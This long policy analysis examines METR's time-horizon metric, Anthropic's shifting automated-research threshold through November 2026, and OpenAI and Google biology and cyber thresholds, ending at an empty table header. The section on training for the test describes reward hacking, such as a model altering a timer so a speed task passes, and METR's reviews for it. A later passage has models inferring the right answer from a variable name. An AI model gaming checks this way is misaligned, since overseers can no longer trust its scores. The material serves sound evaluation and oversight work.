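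Some important abilities, such as choosing a good research direction, are also hard to score because no simple program can check them. Kinniment and colleagues found that models now usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks. A program can check the answers to these tasks, and developers can use the same kind of check to train models by rewarding success.

METR therefore added a few tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. However, Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier METR had rated every model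 clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz said that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

This matters for safety because METR wants to know when AI could take over AI research, which requires judgement as well as coding. A 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks leaves that question largely unanswered. Having only a few judgement tasks also makes it hard to forecast how quickly models will improve at such tasks.

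### Comparing results across task sets

Nguyen and Fithian define a time horizon relative to a particular distribution of tasks. When METR replaces the tasks, it therefore measures a somewhat different quantity, though still in hours.

In February 2026, Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's old tasks, and in November the best public model had one of 27 hours on the new tasks. METR's trend on the new tasks has a doubling time of 3.6 months, which implies that a leading model in February should have had a horizon of about five hours on them. Anyone who put the 12-hour and 27-hour figures on one chart would instead get a doubling time of nearly eight months, and might conclude that progress had slowed sharply.

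The old estimate for Opus 4.6 had a wide confidence interval and may have been too high. The new tasks may also be harder for AI than old tasks that take humans the same amount of time. Either way, the two figures don't belong on the same trend line.

Smaller revisions have also changed the figures. METR's estimate for OpenAI's o3 was 92 minutes in the August 2025 figures that tdo quoted, but it is about 110 minutes in the current version of Kwa and colleagues' paper. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 models on the new set, so at least those 14 can be compared directly. A law with a trigger of, say, 20 hours would have to specify a version of the task set, and the tasks in that version would soon be too easy.

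### Do the tasks resemble real work?

METR chose software tasks partly to learn how much AI can help with AI research. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that can't be scored automatically.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to how people use the results, describing engineers and business people who share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR rejects that reading, saying an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs. It compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who lack an experienced employee's background knowledge. It has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically.

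METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons themselves differed widely in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A single time horizon reported for a model therefore covers only well-specified technical tasks.

Internal data from OpenAI and Google on real research tasks suggest that the gap is large (Naam, 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). In Faisal's account of this analysis, the 80% horizon was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times higher, or roughly six and nine hours.

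One weakness of Naam's comparison is that the higher figures are other people's predictions of a model's METR horizon from its Epoch Capabilities Index score, not METR measurements. The companies' tasks and scoring also differ from METR's. Even so, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks set by its own employees than on METR's original ones, and differences in method would have to be very large to explain a factor of 30 or 40.

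A trigger based on METR's tasks would probably fire before a model could do real research work of the same length. That would be tolerable if the trigger led only to more testing, but not if it halted development.

### Errors in the human times

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the results depend on the people METR timed. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, even if it comes from only a few attempts. Accounting for uncertainty in these times widened the confidence intervals for models' horizons by 14%.

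Discarding failed attempts made a bigger difference. People who give up on a task might well have needed longer than those who finished, so leaving them out makes the task look shorter than it is. When ErnestScribbler took the failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

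The doubling time was much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every variation. If every human completion time is wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon shifts by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people. Their fast times would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and progress would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data and asked METR for more data.

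These results suggest that the time horizon is better suited to tracking the pace of progress than to setting a trigger at a fixed number of hours, because the absolute number is the least certain part of the measure.

Nguyen and Fithian dispute a different assumption, that equal multiples of the time horizon always represent equal improvements. They estimated how hard each task was for AI and compared this with how long it takes humans. Longer tasks were generally harder for AI, but those that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

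METR has also tested its own assumptions. METR (2026) reported in March that a modelling mistake had inflated recent horizons, and correcting it lowered some by up to 20%. In the same analysis, treating all tasks longer than eight hours as eight-hour tasks reduced the 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. More complex statistical models seemed fairly unlikely to give results outside the existing confidence intervals, but this is limited reassurance because those intervals are wide.

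### Why 50%?

A tool that fails half the time is useless for many jobs, so critics ask why METR doesn't report a horizon at 99% reliability. METR answers that this would take many more tasks, and very short ones, for which it is harder to get reliable human times. A few broken tasks would also distort the result, because METR could tell 99% success from 97% only if it were confident that faults in its tests spoiled well under 2% of runs. It expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons do.

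The success rate a time horizon should use depends on the risk. Someone trying to break into a computer system can often tell at once whether an attempt worked, and can try again if it didn't, so a 50% success rate may be enough. A company that wants to hand over a long research project needs far more reliability, since an unnoticed mistake early on can ruin all the work that follows. A policy that used time horizons for both risks would need at least two success rates.

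### Training for the test, and cheating on it

Developers can improve their models' results by training on tasks similar to METR's. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR has published descriptions of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplies most of its tasks between one minute and 16 hours long. The critique counted only 14 tasks between roughly 1.5 and 3.5 hours long, a range that mattered for leading models at the time. Many tasks of that length are cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, which developers already want their models to do well. A developer could buy or generate many similar exercises without seeing METR's private test material.

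Such training would make the model better at those tasks, but the higher score would overstate how much the model had improved at other work of the same length. METR's November set makes the old descriptions less useful, but its results aren't comparable with earlier ones.

Models themselves can also exploit the scoring, which is called reward hacking. For instance, if a task asks for a faster program and the scorer only reads a timer, a model might change the timer. METR searches the runs for signs of reward hacking by hand, with keywords and with language models. Several people then review the suspicious runs and change the scores where necessary. In January, METR also fixed or removed tasks that were too easy to exploit.

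This review adds human judgement to a measure that is appealing partly because a program does the scoring, but that is better than counting a run with a manipulated timer as a success. The model also needs enough computing power to finish the tasks, and METR checks for this. Both checks would matter more if a legal duty depended on the result, because developers would then have a reason to prefer short horizons.

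### Evidence instead of a trigger

None of the laws or company policies described so far uses a time horizon as a trigger, but time horizons have had influence as evidence. Nguyen and Fithian say that METR's chart helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

METR doesn't rely on time horizon alone when it assesses a new model. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) judged it to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. METR based this judgment mainly on another test, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and in an interview. It thought the model was unlikely to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Anthropic included these conclusions in its system card, the safety report it publishes with a model.

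METR has also used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, for a newer metric called the expenditure horizon. This is the level of spending above which a person gives better value than an AI agent. The Decoder reports that people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The metric includes computing and staff costs and counts partial improvements, whereas the time horizon records only success or failure. It may therefore remain useful for longer, although one contest is a narrow basis for measuring AI research ability.

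A legal trigger based on time horizon would be hard to apply even if everyone agreed on the tasks. If a legal duty had applied to models with time horizons of 24 hours or more in February 2026, Opus 4.6 would have been below the trigger on METR's best estimate, but the confidence interval extended far above it. A lawmaker could use the lower end of the interval, which would miss dangerous models, or the upper end, which would catch many harmless ones. The March correction of up to 20% could also have moved a model across a trigger without any change to the model.

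METR also needs a finished model and at least one to two weeks for each measurement, so a time horizon couldn't replace training compute as a first filter. But it could help a regulator decide which models above a compute threshold to examine more closely.

### Who pays for METR and who picks the tasks

METR is funded by donations and says it has never accepted money from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a charitable funding initiative. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts METR's share at about $17 million of the $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND. Later supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK government's AI Security Institute. METR also earns a small part of its income by advising the European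 AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

METR does depend on AI companies for access and cooperation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free usage, which METR describes as significant. It needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. METR drafted its summary on Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. METR's separate assessment of research speed at Anthropic drew on much more internal information.

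METR also helps companies write safety policies, according to its *Progress Report* (2025), and developed an early version of the idea behind frontier safety frameworks. If one of those policies adopted the time horizon, METR could be advising on the rule, designing the test and measuring the result. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove, but outsiders would still have few ways to check a result based on private tasks.

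METR chooses those tasks and the models it measures, and says its chart isn't a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 its list of recent models without a published horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. Those gaps are reasonable for a research group with limited staff, but a regulator relying on the chart would have had no figure for those three models.

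## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

METR developed its time horizon metric partly to learn when AI might take over AI research. Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for this. If AI made AI research much faster, models could gain dangerous abilities before anyone had tested for them or prepared safeguards.

Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy since 2023. The threshold started as a pass rate on a set of tasks, became a description of a junior researcher's job, and now concerns how fast AI capabilities improve. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the current threshold.

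In the table, ASL-3 stands for AI Safety Level 3, Anthropic's name for a package of security measures and restrictions on use.

| Version | What the policy measured | What Anthropic had to do on crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | A 50% pass rate on autonomy tasks | Apply ASL-3 safeguards, and pause if they weren't ready |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Whether AI could "significantly advance AI development" | Have stronger safeguards in place before continuing |
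| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: automating "entry-level AI research work", and "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | First level: show in writing that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Second level: safeguards beyond ASL-3 |
| 2.2, May 2025 | No change | No change |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Whether a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Carry out a list of company plans on security, monitoring and outside review |
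| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, with "progress" clarified | No change |
| 3.2 and 3.3, April and May 2026 | No announced change | 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic oversight body, approve outside reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Whether Anthropic can "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress, or could replace all its research staff with AI | Much the same plans as in 3.0 |

### The 50% pass rate

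The first version of the policy tested whether a model could operate and copy itself without human help. If a model passed half of a set of autonomy tasks, Anthropic had to apply the ASL-3 safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

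The threshold of 50% of tasks was easier to reach than it sounds, because a model passed a task if it succeeded in at least 10% of its attempts. A model that succeeded in one of every ten attempts at half the tasks, and never at the rest, would have reached the threshold while failing 95% of its attempts overall.

When Anthropic published test results in May 2024, it described the 50% mark as a "yellow line", meaning an early warning. An outside critic objected that the policy made it an actual trigger, and that Anthropic had to formally amend the policy if it now considered the trigger too low. No model had crossed it, so the complaint was about how Anthropic would have responded. The policy also required a safety buffer, with tests designed to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in scale below the dangerous level. It was therefore unclear whether 50% marked the danger or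 the buffer. On 15 October 2024 the critic withdrew the accusation after concluding that the policy was ambiguous and hadn't really made that commitment.

Anthropic released version 2.0 the same day and admitted to a related problem. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that its staff had replaced the "placeholder tasks" named in the policy with other autonomy tests that Anthropic thought were better, although one could read the policy as requiring an amendment first. Some of its tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, either of which can raise a score considerably. The tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The people running the tests had a lot of freedom over what went into the seemingly precise pass rate.

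### Automating a junior researcher

Version 2.0 turned the autonomy threshold into a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would get more testing, and Anthropic would prepare safeguards faster, but the safeguards were no longer automatic. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that it had set the original threshold while it was still working out what the threats were, and had since concluded that autonomy at that level didn't call for ASL-3.

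The same version added a threshold for AI research and stopped relying on tests chosen in advance. Anthropic would instead have to argue, using the best evidence available at the time, that each model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

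Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from March 2025, split the research threshold in two. A model would reach the first level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It would reach the second if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", meaning growth in training compute after adjusting for better algorithms. Anthropic could deploy a model only if the model was well below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

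Testing whether a model can do a junior researcher's job is harder than testing it on a set of tasks, because the job requires the kind of judgement that METR has also struggled to score. By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its models were scoring close to the maximum on its AI research tests, so the company asked its own staff whether the model could do the job.

### Asking the staff

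For Opus 4.5, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees, most of them heavy users of its coding tool. None thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher's work. Their median estimate of how much it raised their own productivity was 100%, and the mean was 220%. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, none of 16 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools built around it. Their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, again with a median of 100%.

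These samples are very small. If 16 randomly chosen employees all answer no, up to 17% of all employees could still think the answer is yes (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The employees also weren't randomly chosen. Heavy users know a model's weaknesses best, but they probably also benefit from it most.

People are also bad at estimating productivity. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved enormously since then, but that doesn't make people's estimates accurate. In a later usage survey, METR (2026) distinguished speed from value. Someone who uses AI to make ten charts that nobody would otherwise have made does those tasks much faster but adds little to the research.

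Anthropic acknowledged part of this on 10 February 2026, when it concluded that Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that safety wouldn't depend only on that judgement.

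METR was harsher about the *Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic published that month, the first under the new policy. In its review, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it. Respondents could believe that a model speeds up research substantially and still say that it can't replace a colleague.

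### Doubling the pace of progress

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect two weeks after the decision on Opus 4.6, dropped the comparison with a junior researcher. The new threshold was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

Some readers weren't sure whether the threshold meant doubling AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant AI progress. It described this as a clarification that changed little of substance, and "progress" is the more natural reading. But the two readings lead to very different results. Heavy users had been reporting doubled productivity since Opus 4.5, so if we take their estimates at face value, Anthropic might have crossed a productivity threshold before it wrote the policy.

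The current wording is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
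- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or general productivity.
- If the trend continued, it would have to seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Progress in AI compounds, so "twice as fast" means squaring the yearly growth factor instead of doubling it. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. A company progressing twice as fast would make two years' gains in one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

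This text makes the threshold harder to reach than in version 3.0 by using the fastest sustained pace as the baseline, which is more demanding than an average over 2018–2024. It also makes the threshold easier to reach in one respect, because Anthropic can now act on what it expects instead of waiting for a model that has the required ability.

### The slope of a capability index

Anthropic measures the pace of progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR calls AECI. Anthropic can place unreleased models on it, which Epoch AI usually can't do.

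The calculation itself is simple. An analyst plots each model's index score against its date, chooses a date when the trend may have changed, and fits one line to the models before it and another to those after it. The acceleration is

acceleration = slope of the later line ÷ slope of the earlier line.

Suppose (these numbers are invented) the best model's score rose from 120 in March 2024 to 144 in October 2025, a gain of 24 points in 19 months, or 1.26 a month. If the best public model scored 166 a year later, the new slope would be 22 ÷ 12 = 1.83 points a month and the acceleration would be 1.45, a moderate speed-up. But if the company also had an unreleased internal model that scored 173, the slope would be 2.42 and the acceleration 1.9, nearly a doubling.

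Something similar happened with the real data. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise kept the same pace.

METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

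The result also depends on which companies' models the analyst includes. With all developers' models in the data, METR got an acceleration of only 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic's policy refers to the rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" without specifying whose. On these estimates, the threshold is much further from being met if it covers the whole industry.

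Dividing one slope by another also assumes that a point on the index means the same amount of progress at 170 as at 130. The method does not guarantee this, because the scale comes from fitting a curve to whichever benchmarks exist.

### How much of it is due to AI

Even a perfect measurement of the slope wouldn't show why progress was speeding up. Anthropic has been hiring and using more compute at the same time as its staff have been using better models. A larger training run could explain a jump like the one with Mythos without any contribution from automated research. Separating the causes properly would require a comparison with a company that had the same people and computers but no AI assistance.

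METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the increase from 1 to 1.9 is divided in that proportion, AI contributes 0.72 and everything else 0.18, so without AI Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. That division is too simple because progress might have slowed without AI. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but it also believed that its models had been important in sustaining the faster pace, an effect that wouldn't appear as a change in the slope.

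Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024.

An eightfold increase in code output doesn't mean an eightfold increase in research output. Kwa, who worked on METR's time horizon paper, tried to estimate the actual increase in a note published by METR (2026), which gives a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with. One of the standard economic models in the note, Cobb-Douglas, raises each input to a power that reflects its importance, then multiplies the results. If coding and all other work each count for half, eight times the code output multiplies total output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The note assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise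 as before, but code written by AI may well be longer. One commenter also said they could test more product ideas than before but found good ones no more often.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards and asked how much faster researchers would have to be for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, didn't take part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted material.

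Algorithms are only one source of progress. In Anthropic's example above, a double-speed year brings an 81-fold gain. If compute still grows threefold, algorithms must improve 27-fold (81 ÷ 3) instead of the usual threefold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithms would have to advance three times as fast as normal, which is at the top of the range of 2.5 to 3 times that Cotra considers reasonable.

Researchers also need compute to run experiments, and AI assistance doesn't directly give them more of it. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes 3² = 9 times as much effective labour. Cotra puts the range at four to nine times, then raises the estimate to around ten because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. That estimate is close to the speed-up of about 12 times that Anthropic staff informally report from their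 internal models.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because staff estimates are unreliable, for the reasons METR had given, and the calculation depends heavily on the weight assigned to labour. If that weight is 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling algorithmic progress takes about 4.8 times the labour, and if it is 0.3, about 39 times. Cotra describes the figure of ten as very uncertain. The argument still shows why Anthropic could report large productivity gains for a year while denying that progress had doubled.

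### August to November 2026

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

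METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, then worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz reports that they hadn't expected to find much acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

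Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive drafts of its prospectus, which show its position changing. In the first, filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, Anthropic added that such a delay had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its policy.

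METR published two documents on 5 November. In the first, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it judged that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a legitimate worry, since a description of what makes research faster would help competitors do the same. METR could still share its main conclusions, disclose that redactions had occurred and list the kinds of evidence affected. But outsiders who want to check the estimate must rely mainly on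 the index, which gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, because METR's reasons for trusting the middle of that range are mostly secret. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

The second document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dealt with the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. It calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than Anthropic's "less than two". Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July.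 The measure was too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, although Anthropic's public wording implied otherwise.

The next day, Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, judging by METR's findings and the text of the policy.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November it amended its prospectus again, now stating that it had determined that the company had met the threshold because of its overall pace and the models it expected to build, rather than "what we have observed from current models". It also deleted a statement that it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

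### How both statements can be true

The two statements, made a day apart, are about different things, though they seem to contradict each other. In the system card, Anthropic was assessing one model, Mythos 5.2, which didn't seem close to being able to replace the research staff. The progress observed up to that point also didn't clearly amount to a doubling. In the prospectus, Anthropic was assessing the company's whole rate of progress, including models it hadn't built yet. The words "observe or expect" allow a finding about the company's progress without the same finding about Mythos 5.2.

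There is good reason for a rule of this kind because, as Anthropic acknowledged in the filing, much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. A benchmark score reflects research that took place months earlier, and it takes several models to establish a new slope. If Anthropic had to wait for a statistically clear doubling, the faster research would have been under way for perhaps a year before any new precautions began.

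Acting on expectations also makes the decision almost impossible to check. Zinner points out that METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence it couldn't discuss because of the redactions. Anthropic didn't specify which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, so anyone who thinks it declared the threshold met too early or too late has no figures to support that view.

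### What changed in practice

Little has visibly changed so far. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company wrote in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more.

The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold. It would keep complete logs of critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It would run ambitious research projects on protecting its systems, systematically examine its models for signs of dangerous goals, and become better at finding holes in its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It would also report on this work, with at least one outside reviewer. Anthropic had started some of the work long before November, and it announced in April that the security research projects were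 under way.

The policy also has stricter recommendations for the whole industry, though Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Under these recommendations, a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even the most capable governments couldn't steal its models or use them to cause a catastrophe, that its own chief executive couldn't misuse them, and that the models have no dangerous goals.

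Meeting the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop anything, but version 3.0 includes two conditional commitments that could delay development. Anthropic will delay development as needed if it has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. Such evidence would be hard to get, since competitors keep their best models to themselves. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match those measures or delay.

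### Did Anthropic move the bar for its own convenience?

The timing looks bad, because Anthropic dropped the junior-researcher threshold two weeks after admitting that it was struggling to rule out that its models had reached it. When readers found version 3.0 ambiguous, Anthropic chose the reading that made the threshold harder for a model to reach. Over three years, the consequence of being unprepared went from a promised pause to a list of plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do.

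The early metrics were poor, however. Anthropic set the 50% pass rate for tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and METR now measures public models at up to 27 hours. These models have caused serious problems, but not the runaway replication that the test was meant to warn about, so a pause at 50% would probably have come too early. The junior-researcher description was more closely related to the risk, but it left Anthropic depending on the opinions of 16 or 18 employees. The rate of progress is more closely related still, because the danger is that abilities arrive faster than safeguards. The words "observe or expect" also suggest that Anthropic did not choose this metric for convenience, since without them it could have kept reporting 1.9 as less than two. Anthropic was about to sell shares and may have had legal reasons to be frank with investors, but the wording was already in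 the policy by July.

This defends the changes to the metric but not the weaker consequences, since Anthropic could have adopted a better test of dangerous progress and kept the same pause. Anthropic justifies the weaker consequences in version 3.0 by arguing that a company that pauses alone lets the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and loses its own ability to do safety research. That may be right, but it was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the original promise.

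The newer metrics are also harder for outsiders to check. A critic could compare the 50% pass rate with a published result, argue about it in public, and be shown to be wrong. For its 2026 assessment, METR spent eleven weeks inside the company before forming an opinion, and then couldn't publish most of its reasons. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that it might be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding duties. That sentence remains in version 3.4, but Anthropic has not added one for automated research.

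## OpenAI's and Google's biology and cybersecurity thresholds

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also describe their capability thresholds in words. For biology and cybersecurity, they run tests and treat the scores as evidence of whether a model has crossed a threshold. This evidence is often inconclusive, so how the company handles unclear cases matters a lot. OpenAI has repeatedly treated models in such cases as if they had crossed the threshold.

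### The definitions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each type of risk. A model is High if it makes existing ways of causing severe harm significantly easier, and Critical if it creates a new way. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
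| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks on such targets given only a broad goal |
| What OpenAI must do | Protect the model from theft, and have safeguards in place before release | Have safeguards during development too, and halt development until it has specified adequate ones |

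The comparison with 2021 matters because if OpenAI compared each model with the tools available on its release date, every model might seem to add only a little danger, even if the total increase was large.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels" as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. Google also sets alert thresholds, which are test results meant to warn that a model is approaching a critical level.

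### From test scores to a decision

Each of OpenAI's automated tests has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached High or Critical. A score above the threshold doesn't automatically change the model's classification. The scores go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, which can accept them, ask for deeper study or recommend safeguards. OpenAI's top management makes the final decision.

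OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. It did so as a precaution, and did the same for later models. All four tests for the High threshold in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concern laboratory skills, because OpenAI thinks a lack of practical experience is one of the main obstacles for novices.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
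|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers so that safety training doesn't hide a model's capabilities. Astra reaches 80% on the tacit knowledge test only because of this rule. The test has 60 questions, so Astra's scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 mistakes. Without the rule, it would have needed to answer 10 of the 16 refused questions correctly to reach 80%. It was correct on 86% of the questions it answered, so it probably could have done this unless the refused questions were much harder.

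Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat the model as High. OpenAI acknowledged that two of the three tests may be saturated, and that laboratory studies with human participants might change its conclusion.

OpenAI ruled out Critical in biology using four other tests, in which the model predicts experimental results, such as how well different coronaviruses enter cells. Astra didn't reach the indicative threshold on any of them. These thresholds are tentative. OpenAI set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and wrote that choosing them was difficult.

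A low score can be weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. In an older test for the Critical threshold, the model had to identify the one protein out of five that binds to its target. Random guessing should succeed about 20% of the time, but Astra scored 0%. OpenAI retired the test, partly because some earlier versions of the model had worked out from the name of a software variable that there was only one right answer.

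### GPT-5.3-Codex and cybersecurity

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that past cyberattacks with severe consequences had all required three skills, and OpenAI had a test for each: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently.

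| Test | Task | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
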